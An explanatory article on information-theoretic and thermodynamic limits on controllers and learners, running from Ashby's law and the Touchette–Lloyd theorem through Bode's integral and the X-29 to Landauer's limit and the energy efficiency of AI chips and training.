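A controller needs information to steer a system, just as a forecaster needs it to predict one. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he proposed a general limit on controllers, which he called the law of requisite variety.

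### Requisite variety

A dial with 32 positions, numbered 0 to 31, can start in any of them. A regulator may then turn it clockwise by 0 to 7 steps, and aims to leave it in the same position every time. If the regulator turns the dial by the same amount from two different starting positions, it ends in two different positions. Each final position can therefore come from at most eight starting positions, one for each amount of turn, so the 32 starting positions must lead to at least 32/8, or four, final ones. The regulator can achieve four by turning the dial to the next multiple of eight, or leaving it in place if it is already on one.

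Ashby's law generalises this. If each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. For a given set of disturbances, only having more responses can lower this minimum.

The law takes into account how many responses a regulator has, but not what the regulator knows. With 32 possible turns, the law allows a regulator to bring the dial to the same final position every time. A regulator that cannot see the dial still can't do this, because whatever turn it picks, the dial remains equally likely to be in any of the 32 positions. Ashby and Roger Conant later argued, in the good regulator theorem, that the best regulators must model what they regulate. A more recent theorem measures the information in a regulator's actions, without reference to its internal workings.

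### One bit of information for one bit of entropy

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), considered a system in state X, a controller that takes an action A, and the state Y that results. They measured the controller's success by how far it lowers the entropy of the system, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). A controller usually has to do more than that, but it cannot hold a system in a chosen state without making the state predictable. Their theorem is

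ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X; A).

The first term on the right is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy, whose actions are independent of the state X, can achieve from any starting distribution. The second is the mutual information between the state and the action. A sighted policy can therefore reduce entropy by at most one bit more than this maximum for each bit of information its actions carry about the state.

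The simplest case is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch achieves nothing, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. A controller that can see the switch uses that one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, by flipping the switch only when it is on so that it always ends up off.

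Ashby's result for the dial also follows. Turning the dial blindly never lowers its entropy, so the blind term is zero. An action chosen from eight possible turns carries at most 3 bits of information about the dial. The dial starts with 5 bits of entropy, so at least 2 bits must remain, which requires at least four possible positions.

Some systems lose entropy even when the controller has no information about them. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, so the entropy of its position falls to zero even if the controller does nothing. The blind term accounts for this reduction, which is due to the bowl.

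Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) rests the proof on the idea that a sighted policy is a collection of blind ones. Take all the occasions on which the policy chooses some particular action a. On those occasions the state has a narrower distribution than usual, because the policy chooses a only in certain states. But within that group the action never varies, so the policy does exactly what a blind policy would do if it always chose a and started from the narrower distribution. The entropy within the group can therefore fall by no more than the blind maximum. Averaging over all actions gives

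H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ ΔH(best blind).

The starting entropy H(X) is H(X | A) + I(X; A), by the definition of mutual information. The final entropy H(Y) is at least H(Y | A), because knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the result. Combining these two facts with the inequality gives the theorem. The argument does not assume a linear system or a particular controller design.

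### A guessing game

*Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, illustrates it with a game. A computer picks a five-bit string at random and the player submits a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player can submit any string except 00000, for example 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, and each of 30 other strings has probability 1/32. The final entropy is 2/32 × 4 + 30/32 × 5, or 4.94 bits, which is hardly less than the 5 bits at the start. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones, which matches two of the 32 strings. Each further bit doubles the number of matches:

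| Bits seen | Strings matched | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Theorem's limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The limits in the last column are one bit higher than the number of bits seen because a blind policy can remove one bit of uncertainty for some starting distributions. For example, if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, a player who always submits 11111 makes the output certain. No blind policy can remove more than one bit, because a fixed guess turns at most two strings into the same output.

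The fifth bit removes 2.83 bits of entropy on its own. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total removed.

An observer can also use the theorem in reverse, to infer that a policy uses information about what it controls. An observer who knows only that the entropy fell from 5 bits to 2.83 can conclude that the player's actions carried at least 2.17 − 1, or 1.17, bits about the computer's string. The true figure is 4 bits, and the observer can get closer to it by changing which strings the computer picks from. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player matches every one and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which implies at least 3 bits of information.

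*Proof Explained* also describes a harsher game, in which a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the other 31 strings at random. Blind policies cannot lower the entropy in this game, whatever the starting distribution, so the blind term is zero. The same experiment now gives a lower bound of 4 bits, which equals the true value.

### Why the blind policy gets to choose its start

The theorem would be false if it compared a sighted policy with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution, although that comparison would be more natural. The harsher game gives a counterexample. If the computer picks 01111 or 11111 with equal probability, the starting entropy is 1 bit. A player who knows which one it picked always matches it and brings the entropy down to zero. A blind player is wrong half the time, which leaves a final entropy of 1 + ½ log₂ 31, or 3.48 bits, so one bit of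 information improves the result by 3.48 bits.

The theorem still holds because its blind policy may start from a distribution in which the computer always picks 11111. A blind player starting there keeps the entropy at zero, so the theorem's limit for the sighted player is 0 + 1 bits, which is the amount the sighted player removes. The proof has to allow the blind policy such a starting point because each action of a sighted policy has its own, narrower starting distribution.

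The theorem covers a single action. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, explain that when a controller acts repeatedly, only new information lowers the entropy further, so a second reading that repeats the first doesn't help. They add that engineers often care about other quantities, such as power or speed, for which general limits are still missing. For one kind of microscopic motor, researchers have shown that the gain in power over blind control is at most proportional to the information used per step, and the gain in particle flow is at most proportional to the square root of that information.

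### When the bound says nothing

The generous baseline can leave the theorem with no content. Suppose it rains on half of all days and someone has an errand to run. They can take an umbrella, leave it or stay at home, and the day counts as a success if they go out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it's dry. A person who succeeds 99 per cent of the time needs at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. The same calculation gave 0.53 bits for a sensor that is right nine times in ten.

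The Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not require a controller to have any information in order to reduce entropy. Someone who goes out properly equipped for the weather 99 per cent of the time leaves 0.08 bits of entropy in the outcome, and so removes 0.92 of the original one bit. Someone who always stays at home fails every day but removes the full bit without looking out of the window, because entropy measures only how predictable the outcome is, not whether it is a success.

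A theorem published online in August 2026 repairs this by measuring how far the outcomes are from a goal. The goal is a set of probabilities for the outcomes, and a policy's loss is the average divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of its outcomes from that goal. If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss in each state is log₂(1/p), where p is the policy's probability of success in that state. The baseline is the best blind policy from the same starting distribution. A sighted policy can improve on that baseline by at most I(X; A), plus a correction that shrinks to zero as the sighted policy approaches the goal. For a policy that meets the goal exactly, this becomes

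I(X; A) ≥ loss of the best blind policy.

This exact version can be proved by comparing the successful policy with a blind one that chooses each action as often overall as the successful policy does, but ignores the state. The average divergence between the two policies' choices is I(X; A). Outcomes depend on the choices and the state, so by the data processing inequality they diverge by no more than the choices do. The successful policy's outcomes match the goal, so this blind policy's loss is at most I(X; A). The best blind policy does at least as well, so its loss is also at most I(X; A).

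In the errand example, the best blind policy tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It succeeds half the time in either weather, which is a loss of 1 bit. Anyone who always makes the right choice must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

The theorem also applies to a service that can break down in six ways and has five possible repairs. Each fault has at least one repair that works, and the policy always picks a working repair. The frequencies of the faults and the list of what each repair fixes are enough to calculate how much information this requires, without observing the policy's actions. The result is considerably higher than the Touchette–Lloyd figure.

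A simpler version shows why. Suppose that six equally likely faults fall into three pairs and that each of three repairs fixes one pair. A blind policy does best by choosing each repair a third of the time, for a loss of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A policy that always succeeds must therefore use at least 1.58 bits of information about the fault, and 1.58 bits is enough. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem limits how much entropy a policy can remove, and this policy removes all of the starting entropy, which is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. But a blind policy can remove 2 bits if the starting fault is equally likely to be any of the four that its repair doesn't fix, because failure is then certain. The theorem's minimum is the difference, only 0.58 bits.

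The new theorem also covers goals that call for deliberately unpredictable behavior. For example, a good poker player raises, calls or folds a given hand with certain probabilities so that opponents cannot exploit a pattern. This would count as poor control under a measure based on entropy alone.

The theorem's measure of loss is infinite for any policy that never succeeds in some state. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Someone who always takes an umbrella succeeds half the time, just like someone who tosses a coin, but has an infinite loss because they never succeed on dry days. The theorem therefore limits how well a policy does across all states, and a policy that does well on average may have an infinite loss because of one rare state.

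### The password

Both theorems limit how much a controller can achieve with a given amount of information. The researcher John Wentworth conjectured a similar limit on what he called bits of optimisation. He imagined an agent that receives a random goal, observes something about its environment and then acts. He defined the amount of optimisation as the most information that the outcome can carry about the goal. For example, if someone who sees only the outcome could work out which of 1,024 goals the agent had, the agent has achieved 10 bits of optimisation. His conjecture is that observing one more bit allows at most one more bit of optimisation.

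The switch fits the conjecture, since one bit of observation gives the agent one bit of optimisation. An agent that can see the switch can choose whether it ends up on or off, but without seeing it the agent has no influence on the result.

A password-protected channel is a counterexample. Suppose that a channel carries a million bits per use if the user enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. An agent that doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so it sends an average of about 1,000,000/2^50 bits per use, or roughly a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password can send any million-bit message. Fifty bits of observation have therefore added almost a million bits of optimisation.

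This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which concerns how certain an agent makes a single outcome, whereas Wentworth's measure counts how many different outcomes the agent can bring about. Without the password, the channel's output is nearly always zero, and with it, the output is whatever message suits the agent's goal. The password therefore gives the agent a choice of outcomes but hardly changes the entropy of the outcome for any one goal, because the output is almost certain either way.

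Suppose instead that the 50-bit password protects a store of a million random bits, and that anyone who enters it can erase them all. An agent with 50 bits of information can then remove a million bits of entropy. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem still holds because its blind policy may start from a distribution in which the password is always the same, and a policy that always enters that password also removes a million bits. The theorem's limit is therefore that million plus the agent's 50 bits, or 1,000,050 bits. This limit is correct, but it doesn't help the store's owner.

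Wentworth then asked by how much, at most, one observed bit can increase optimisation. It can more than double it, since observation takes the switch from zero bits of optimisation to one. Doubling might seem to be the limit because an agent that has not seen k bits can guess them and be right once in 2^k attempts. But guessing does not help with the switch, where a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good. Real locks work much like the example, so an agent that has observed only 50 bits may still be able to do a lot.

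### How many bits keep an unstable system in place?

In a chaotic system, a forecaster loses one bit of precision each time the error doubles. To hold such a system still, a controller must make up for that loss at every step, for as long as it runs.

Suppose the error in some quantity doubles at each step unless the controller corrects it, and the controller knows only that the error lies in a certain interval. If the controller receives R bits, it can tell which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains the error and shift that part back to the centre. The remaining uncertainty doubles by the next step, so the width of the interval changes by a factor of 2/2^R. With less than one bit per step, on average, the interval grows without limit. With exactly one bit its width stays the same, but any new disturbance adds to the width permanently, so the controller needs more than one bit per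 step to keep the error bounded when disturbances continue.

The data-rate theorem extends this to any linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current variables plus the controller's action. Such a system has a set of independent patterns of movement, each of which grows or shrinks by a fixed factor λ (its eigenvalue) per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the critical rate as

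R = Σ log₂ |λ|,

where the sum covers only the patterns that grow. If the factors are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the controller needs more than log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.5, or about 1.58, bits per step. The third pattern dies out by itself and needs no information. As *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) points out, the critical rate depends only on the product of the growth factors. It is the same for every controller.

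A noisy channel makes the task harder. If a message arrives wrong, the resulting error doubles at each step until later messages correct it, so the channel must become reliable about old messages faster than old errors grow. An ordinary average rate of information is not enough to ensure this. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, over a noisy channel, each growing pattern needs its own reliable stream of messages.

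The eigenvalue formula applies only to linear systems. If a nonlinear system only has to stay near a resting point, engineers can use the eigenvalues of its linear approximation there. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* emphasises that, farther away, holding a system at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting state become fundamentally different problems. In a linear system, one formula covers all three.

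The same reasoning also holds for nonlinear systems. Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem to the logistic map, a simple chaotic system in which each value x leads to rx(1 − x). If every action available to the controller stretches small intervals by a factor of at least 2^λ on average, blind control increases the uncertainty about x by at least λ bits per step. The controller must therefore gather at least λ bits per step to keep that uncertainty from growing.

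A controller with limited strength can also fail even when it has complete information. Suppose the error doubles at each step and the controller can then reduce it by at most one unit. An error of 0.9 grows to 1.8, which the controller can reduce to 0.8, but an error of 1.1 grows to 2.2, which it can reduce only to 1.2. Once the error exceeds one unit, it keeps growing whatever the controller knows and however it works.

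### Bode's integral

The minimum information rate set by the data-rate theorem is usually far below what sensors supply. The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable that errors in its pitch (the angle of its nose) could grow in proportion to e^(6t), with t in seconds, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. By the theorem, a controller needs more than 6/ln 2, or about 8.7, bits per second to hold the nose steady. A single sensor that supplies an 8-bit reading 40 times a second delivers 320 bits per second. Yet several teams of engineers failed to find a controller that met the official requirements.

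Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why in a lecture in Tampa, Florida. There, Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, relied on a result by Hendrik Bode, who had worked on feedback long before. Feedback reduces the effect of some disturbances but amplifies others, depending on how fast they fluctuate. The sensitivity |S(ω)| is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback, at frequency ω. A value below 1 is an improvement. For a stable system, Bode's integral is

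∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0,

taken over all frequencies from zero upwards. Any improvement at some frequencies requires an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable system, the right-hand side is π times the sum of the growth rates, so the deterioration must outweigh the improvement.

Stein called the conserved quantity dirt and compared a control engineer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. In theory, the engineer could spread the dirt thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. But motors, sensors and computers respond predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth, so all the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

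Balancing a stick on a hand shows the effect. The stick's tilt grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length, so short sticks fall over faster. Stein put a person's available bandwidth at about 2 hertz. If the person spreads the unavoidable amplification of disturbances evenly over that range, the amplification factor is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick and about 12 for a ten-centimetre stick. Stein noted that the difficulty rises steeply for sticks shorter than a foot and a half.

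### What did the X-29 prove?

For the X-29, Stein used a growth rate of 6 per second and an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second (about 6 hertz). The aircraft also had to respond well to anything slower than 3 radians per second. If the sensitivity rises steadily up to that frequency and then stays level, Bode's integral gives a peak of

exp((6π + 3)/40),

or about 1.73. Military standards required a phase margin of 45 degrees. The phase margin is how far the feedback signal can lag behind, in degrees of a cycle, before the aircraft becomes unstable. A peak of no more than 1.31 would guarantee 45 degrees, but on these assumptions it would take about twice the available bandwidth. Stein found that a realistic version of his idealised design reached only 35. According to Stein, no team ever found an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the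 requirement.

Stein concluded that a short calculation at the start would have saved years of argument among the teams. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked that calculation against detailed models of the X-29. The integral itself held, with the same value to four decimal places for three versions of one control loop that differed in their filters and corrections.

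Stein's premises were less secure. He treated the available bandwidth as a fixed property of the hardware, and attributed the limit of 40 radians per second mainly to vibrations of the airframe and the speed of the computers. Grauer found that the vibrations began at about 70 radians per second. The limit of 40 came mostly from the interaction between the control law and the actuators, which move the control surfaces. Without a particular correction in the control law, the effective bandwidth was only 16. Since the bandwidth depends partly on the controller, a limit calculated from it does not hold for every controller.

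A high peak does not strictly rule out a phase margin of 45 degrees either, although a low peak guarantees a good margin. One of Grauer's six models had a peak of 1.8 and a margin of exactly 45 degrees, in flight conditions where the aircraft was less unstable. In the two most unstable models, the margins were about 35 degrees, as Stein had calculated. Bode's integral proves that every controller of the kind it covers must amplify disturbances at some frequencies if it reduces them at others. The claim that no controller could meet the specification also rests on an estimate of the bandwidth and on the failure of several capable teams to meet it.

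Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed to produce a quieter sonic boom. A bandwidth estimate based only on the hardware made the aircraft look more robust than it did in detailed models. Grauer considers the calculation useful for insight but too imprecise to set accurate limits.

Bode's integral also assumes that the aircraft and the controller are linear and that neither changes over time. A neural network that flew the X-29 would generally be nonlinear, so the formula would not apply to it in this form. Of the limits discussed so far, this one depends most on the controller's design, although it came closest to what engineers experienced.

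### What a sensor allows

In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022), Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli derive limits for robots that hold for any policy, including nonlinear ones. They measure how much task-relevant information a sensor provides, then use a generalised form of Fano's inequality to turn this into a ceiling on the reward that any policy can expect. For tasks with several steps, they calculate the ceiling backwards from the last step. The coin limit of 90 per cent is the same kind of ceiling.

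One of their tests concerned a robot that has to avoid obstacles using a depth sensor, which measures distances along a number of rays. With five rays, no policy could achieve an expected reward above 0.79. With 50 rays, a neural network they trained achieved about 0.86, so an engineer who has the five-ray sensor and needs that reward has to change the sensor. They also varied the sensor's range. A neural network using a range of 1.5 metres did better than any policy could with a range of 0.9 metres.

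One sensor is better than another for a task if a policy using it exceeds the upper bound on what any policy could achieve with the other. This comparison doesn't require finding the best policy for either sensor. Engineers usually train a policy for each sensor and see which does better, but the worse result may only reflect a worse policy.

The researchers calculated the ceiling of 0.79 from a sample of simulated cases, so it holds with 95 per cent confidence rather than with certainty. It also assumes a particular level of sensor noise and mix of environments, and it would no longer apply if the robot could learn about obstacles in some other way, such as by bumping into them. Anyone using the figure as a guarantee would need to check that these assumptions hold.

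### Influencing and being influenced

A controller uses its observations to choose actions, and its actions change what it observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), proved a limit on these two kinds of influence combined. Plasticity is their term for the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions, and empowerment is the influence of its actions on later observations. They measure both in bits of directed information, which separates the two directions by counting only the information that earlier events in one sequence give about later events in the other, beyond what the other's own past already gives.

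Their definitions treat the agent and its environment symmetrically. Each receives symbols from the other and sends symbols back, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and vice versa.

The limit follows from a conservation law. The mutual information between the sequence of actions and the sequence of observations is exactly the sum of its two directed parts, plasticity and empowerment. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. If an agent has 4 possible actions and 16 possible observations, each action carries at most 2 bits and each observation at most 4. Over 10 steps, the actions carry at most 20 bits and the observations at most 40, so plasticity and empowerment together cannot exceed 20 bits. In general, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* gives the limit as the smaller of these two totals and proves that no tighter limit holds for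 all agents and environments.

At one extreme of the trade-off between plasticity and empowerment, an agent's past observations completely determine its actions, so they add no information beyond what the environment has already sent. At the other extreme, an agent that ignores its observations and acts at random can have a great deal of empowerment but has no plasticity.

This theorem assumes almost nothing about the agent, which may have any design and memory. But the limit grows with the number of possible actions and observations. A language model that reads and writes 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a limit of about 15,600 bits. It can have thousands of bits of both plasticity and empowerment, so the trade-off matters only for agents close to the limit.

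The two quantities also don't measure how well an agent controls anything. A thermostat that keeps a room at almost exactly 20 degrees is doing its job nearly perfectly, but it sees almost the same reading all day. A constant reading carries no information, so the thermostat has almost no empowerment.

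## What do energy and the second law forbid a learning machine?

Touchette and Lloyd proved that a controller that knows one more bit about a system can remove one more bit of entropy from it. If the system is a gas, this seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, because an engine could turn the lower entropy into work. James Clerk Maxwell raised this problem in 1867. The solution implies that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and physicists have used this minimum to derive limits on prediction and learning.

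### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

Maxwell imagined a box of gas at a uniform temperature, divided by a wall with a small door. A tiny being, which Lord Kelvin later called a demon, watches the molecules and lets only fast ones through in one direction and only slow ones in the other. One side grows hot and the other cold, although nobody has done any work. A heat engine could then run on the temperature difference, and the demon and the engine together would be a perpetual motion machine.

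In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box, surrounded by air at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and looks to see which half holds the molecule. It then attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by pushing the partition into the empty half, lifts the weight. A single molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so expanding from half the box to the whole box yields work of

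kT ln 2.

Heat from the air supplies this energy, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. A demon that didn't look would attach the weight on the wrong side half the time and gain nothing on average, so a demon that looks seems to use one bit of knowledge to turn heat into work.

The box is back in its starting state, but the demon's memory still holds a record of where the molecule was. The machine completes its cycle only when the demon clears that record. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that clearing a memory releases heat, and Charles Bennett used this in 1982 to explain why the demon does not violate the second law.

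Suppose the memory is a second one-molecule box, in which a molecule on the left means 0 and one on the right means 1. Resetting it to 0 must work for either starting position. The demon can remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. This compression takes kT ln 2 of work, which leaves the box as heat and equals all the work the demon gained.

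The calculation covers one design of memory, but Landauer's limit is the general claim that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat on average, whatever the memory is made of. If an eraser released less heat than this, the demon could use it with Szilard's engine to gain net work in every cycle, which the second law forbids. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that it is circular to defend the second law against the demon with a limit that assumes the law. Bennett accepted this but maintained that the limit explains how real machines come to obey the law. Landauer's limit on computers therefore rests on the same tested physical law as Carnot's limit on heat engines.

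The limit applies to the entropy of what the machine erases. A bit that is 0 nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so erasing many such bits together can take as little as 0.47 kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Clearing a duplicate has no minimum energy requirement if the original remains, because the machine can use the original to set the duplicate back to zero.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured the heat released by erasing a bit in 2012. They held a microscopic bead in a trap with two wells, representing 0 and 1, and forced it into a chosen well wherever it started. As they erased more slowly, the average heat fell towards the limit of kT ln 2. Other groups have since tested this limit with tiny magnets and a single trapped ion.

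### The price of useless memory

A system that follows a changing signal keeps replacing old information with new. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, calculated how much energy this wastes. They defined a system's memory as the mutual information between its state and the current value of the signal, and its predictive power as the mutual information between the same state and the next value. Each time the signal changes, the system wastes on average

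kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power),

with both quantities in bits. The difference, which they called nostalgia, is information about the present that does not help to predict what comes next.

For example, suppose a signal is either 0 or 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of switching at each step. A system whose state always matches the current value has 1 bit of memory and 0.53 bits of predictive power, so it wastes at least 0.47 bits' worth of energy per step, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum would rise to 1 bit's worth if the signal were a new coin toss each time, and fall to zero if the signal never changed.

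The proof uses free energy, the most work anyone could extract from the system at a given temperature. It equals the system's average energy minus kT ln 2 for each bit of uncertainty about its state that remains when the signal is known. When the signal changes, the system has not yet reacted, so the work done on it equals the change in its average energy. Its free energy rises by less than this work if the new signal value leaves more uncertainty about the state than the old value did. The difference is the wasted work, and by the definition of mutual information it equals the nostalgia times kT ln 2.

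Between changes, the system settles towards equilibrium and wastes more energy, so total nostalgia is a lower limit on total waste. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that this limit assumes settling never increases free energy. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that in simple models nostalgia accounts for all the waste when the signal changes very slowly. When the signal changes faster, nostalgia accounts for only part of the waste, and they found a minimum for that part.

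Still and colleagues' theorem doesn't require a system to dissipate energy merely to keep old facts. If a system records one reading and never changes the record, the total nostalgia from that record can never exceed the number of bits the record first held, however long the system keeps it. The theorem also assumes that the system starts in equilibrium, that its next state depends only on its present state and the signal, and that it doesn't influence the signal. The last assumption excludes a robot whose movements change what its camera records.

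### Entropy production as a ceiling on learning

Still and colleagues treated the system's way of responding as fixed. A learner changes how it responds, and Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, calculated the entropy those changes produce for a model neuron. The neuron has to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for a set of inputs by adjusting its weights. Heat makes each weight jitter, a spring-like force pulls it towards zero, and a learning rule pushes it up or down.

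They proved that the information the neuron's answers carry about the correct labels, summed over all inputs, cannot exceed the total entropy production of the weights. Entropy production is the heat released divided by the temperature, plus any increase in the entropy of the weights. If the neuron learns 1,000 random labels perfectly, its weights must produce at least 1,000 bits of entropy. If all of that entropy production came from heat released at 300 kelvin, the heat would be at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

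Fast learning releases more heat than this minimum. For a neuron with one weight, Goldt and Seifert derived a formula for the heat released when the learning force increases steadily to its final strength. If the increase takes ten times as long as the weight needs to settle, the neuron releases 18 per cent of the heat it would release if the full force were applied at once. If the increase takes a hundred times as long, the neuron releases about 2 per cent.

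*Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) extended the limit to inputs the neuron has not seen before. A second network, the teacher, labels the inputs by a fixed rule, which the neuron has to infer from examples. In very large networks, the information that the neuron's answer carries about the correct label of a new input cannot exceed the entropy production of a single weight. An error rate of 10 per cent requires 0.53 bits of this information, so each weight must produce at least that much entropy. For a million weights, this comes to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules at room temperature.

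These proofs cover a wide range of learning rules, but only for a single layer of weights that move and fluctuate as Goldt and Seifert assume. A digital chip stores its weights differently. A limit on learners in general would need broader assumptions and a careful account of where the entropy goes.

Some work borrows the vocabulary of thermodynamics without setting a limit on energy. In *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, Okanohara (2026) derives a minimum "entropy production" for training from how far the distribution of a model's parameters has to move. Okanohara explains in a footnote that this quantity differs from the entropy production that physicists define through heat. The minimum also depends on how engineers represent the network. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every output the same but changes the distance, and therefore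 the minimum.

### Who pays for the blank memory?

In Goldt and Seifert's one-weight example, the neuron can learn almost a full bit while releasing almost no heat, if it learns slowly enough. Instead, the weight's entropy increases by about a bit, because its final position depends on a random label. The neuron has used up blank memory, much as the demon does when it records the molecule's position. To learn something unrelated with the same weight, it has to erase the old label and release the heat that Landauer's principle requires.

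*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) starts from a general version of Goldt and Seifert's inequality, which assumes that the learner and its data do not change at the same instant and that the learner exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature. By the data processing inequality, a learner gains no more information about its environment than about its data. If its memory also ends each cycle with the same entropy it started with, it can gain at most one bit about its environment for every kT ln 2 of heat it releases. At 300 kelvin, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

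They then prove that without this condition there is no limit. Suppose somebody gives the learner a register of n zeros. For each bit of data, the learner flips the corresponding zero if the data bit is 1 and leaves it alone if it is 0. The register now holds a perfect copy of the data. Repeating the operation would undo it, so nothing has been erased, and the learner can in principle produce arbitrarily little heat if it works slowly enough. It has gained up to n bits using almost no energy because someone else supplied the energy to prepare the zeros.

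A supply of blank memory therefore resembles a battery hidden inside a supposed perpetual motion machine. The theorem holds only if this supply is counted, but the energy is too small to affect an electricity bill. A terabyte of zeros saves the learner only 8 × 10¹² × kT ln 2, or about 23 billionths of a joule.

### How far above the limit are real chips?

Nvidia rates its Blackwell B200 AI chip at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second and 1,000 watts. That is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase 155 million bits at Landauer's limit.

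How far the chip is above the minimum energy depends on how many bits an operation has to erase. An operation that replaces two 16-bit numbers with one 16-bit result discards at least 16 bits if the inputs were random. On that assumption, the chip uses about ten million times the minimum energy. But an ordinary multiplier also discards intermediate results in its logic gates. If that amounts to 1,000 bits per operation, which is a rough guess, the chip uses about 155,000 times the minimum. Engineers could then double its efficiency 17 times before they had to change the way it computes.

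The gap between the energy used and the thermodynamic minimum is far larger for learning as a whole. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models, took about 7.3 billion joules, or 2,000 kilowatt-hours. They assume an efficiency of 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, about a ninth of the B200's rating. If the model stores 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues measured in similar models, it holds 3.6 billion bits. The minimum heat for acquiring them is about 10⁻¹¹ joules, so training used roughly 7 × 10²⁰ times that much energy.

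Hardware accounts for only part of that factor. Training took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 500 billion for each bit the model stores, and none of these theorems implies that learning needs so many. A better learning algorithm could save far more energy than running the present one on a perfect chip. The second law does not determine how much computation learning requires, which is a question for complexity theory.

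### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that discard information, and a computer can avoid discarding it. An exclusive-or gate turns two bits into one, so its inputs cannot be recovered from its output. If the gate also outputs one of the inputs, the other can be recovered, so no information is lost. Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer to blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards to return its working memory to the starting state. Landauer's limit then applies only to erasing the answer and any inputs the machine no longer needs.

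Such a reversible computer would make the slack figures for chips irrelevant, because the minimum number of erasures per operation would fall to almost zero. It would have to run slowly to give off almost no heat, and it would need more memory and steps than an ordinary computer. These are serious engineering obstacles, but a proof that every intelligent machine must use at least a certain amount of energy would first have to rule out reversible machines.

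Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, derives a minimum power for a given level of intelligence by assuming that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations. He reasons that planning involves merging possible histories and overwriting memories. Yet a reversible computer could run the same planning program and erase only a fraction of the bits. The energy limit follows from his assumption in a few lines, so the theorem is only as convincing as the assumption. Perrier says it is unclear how far the approach generalises.

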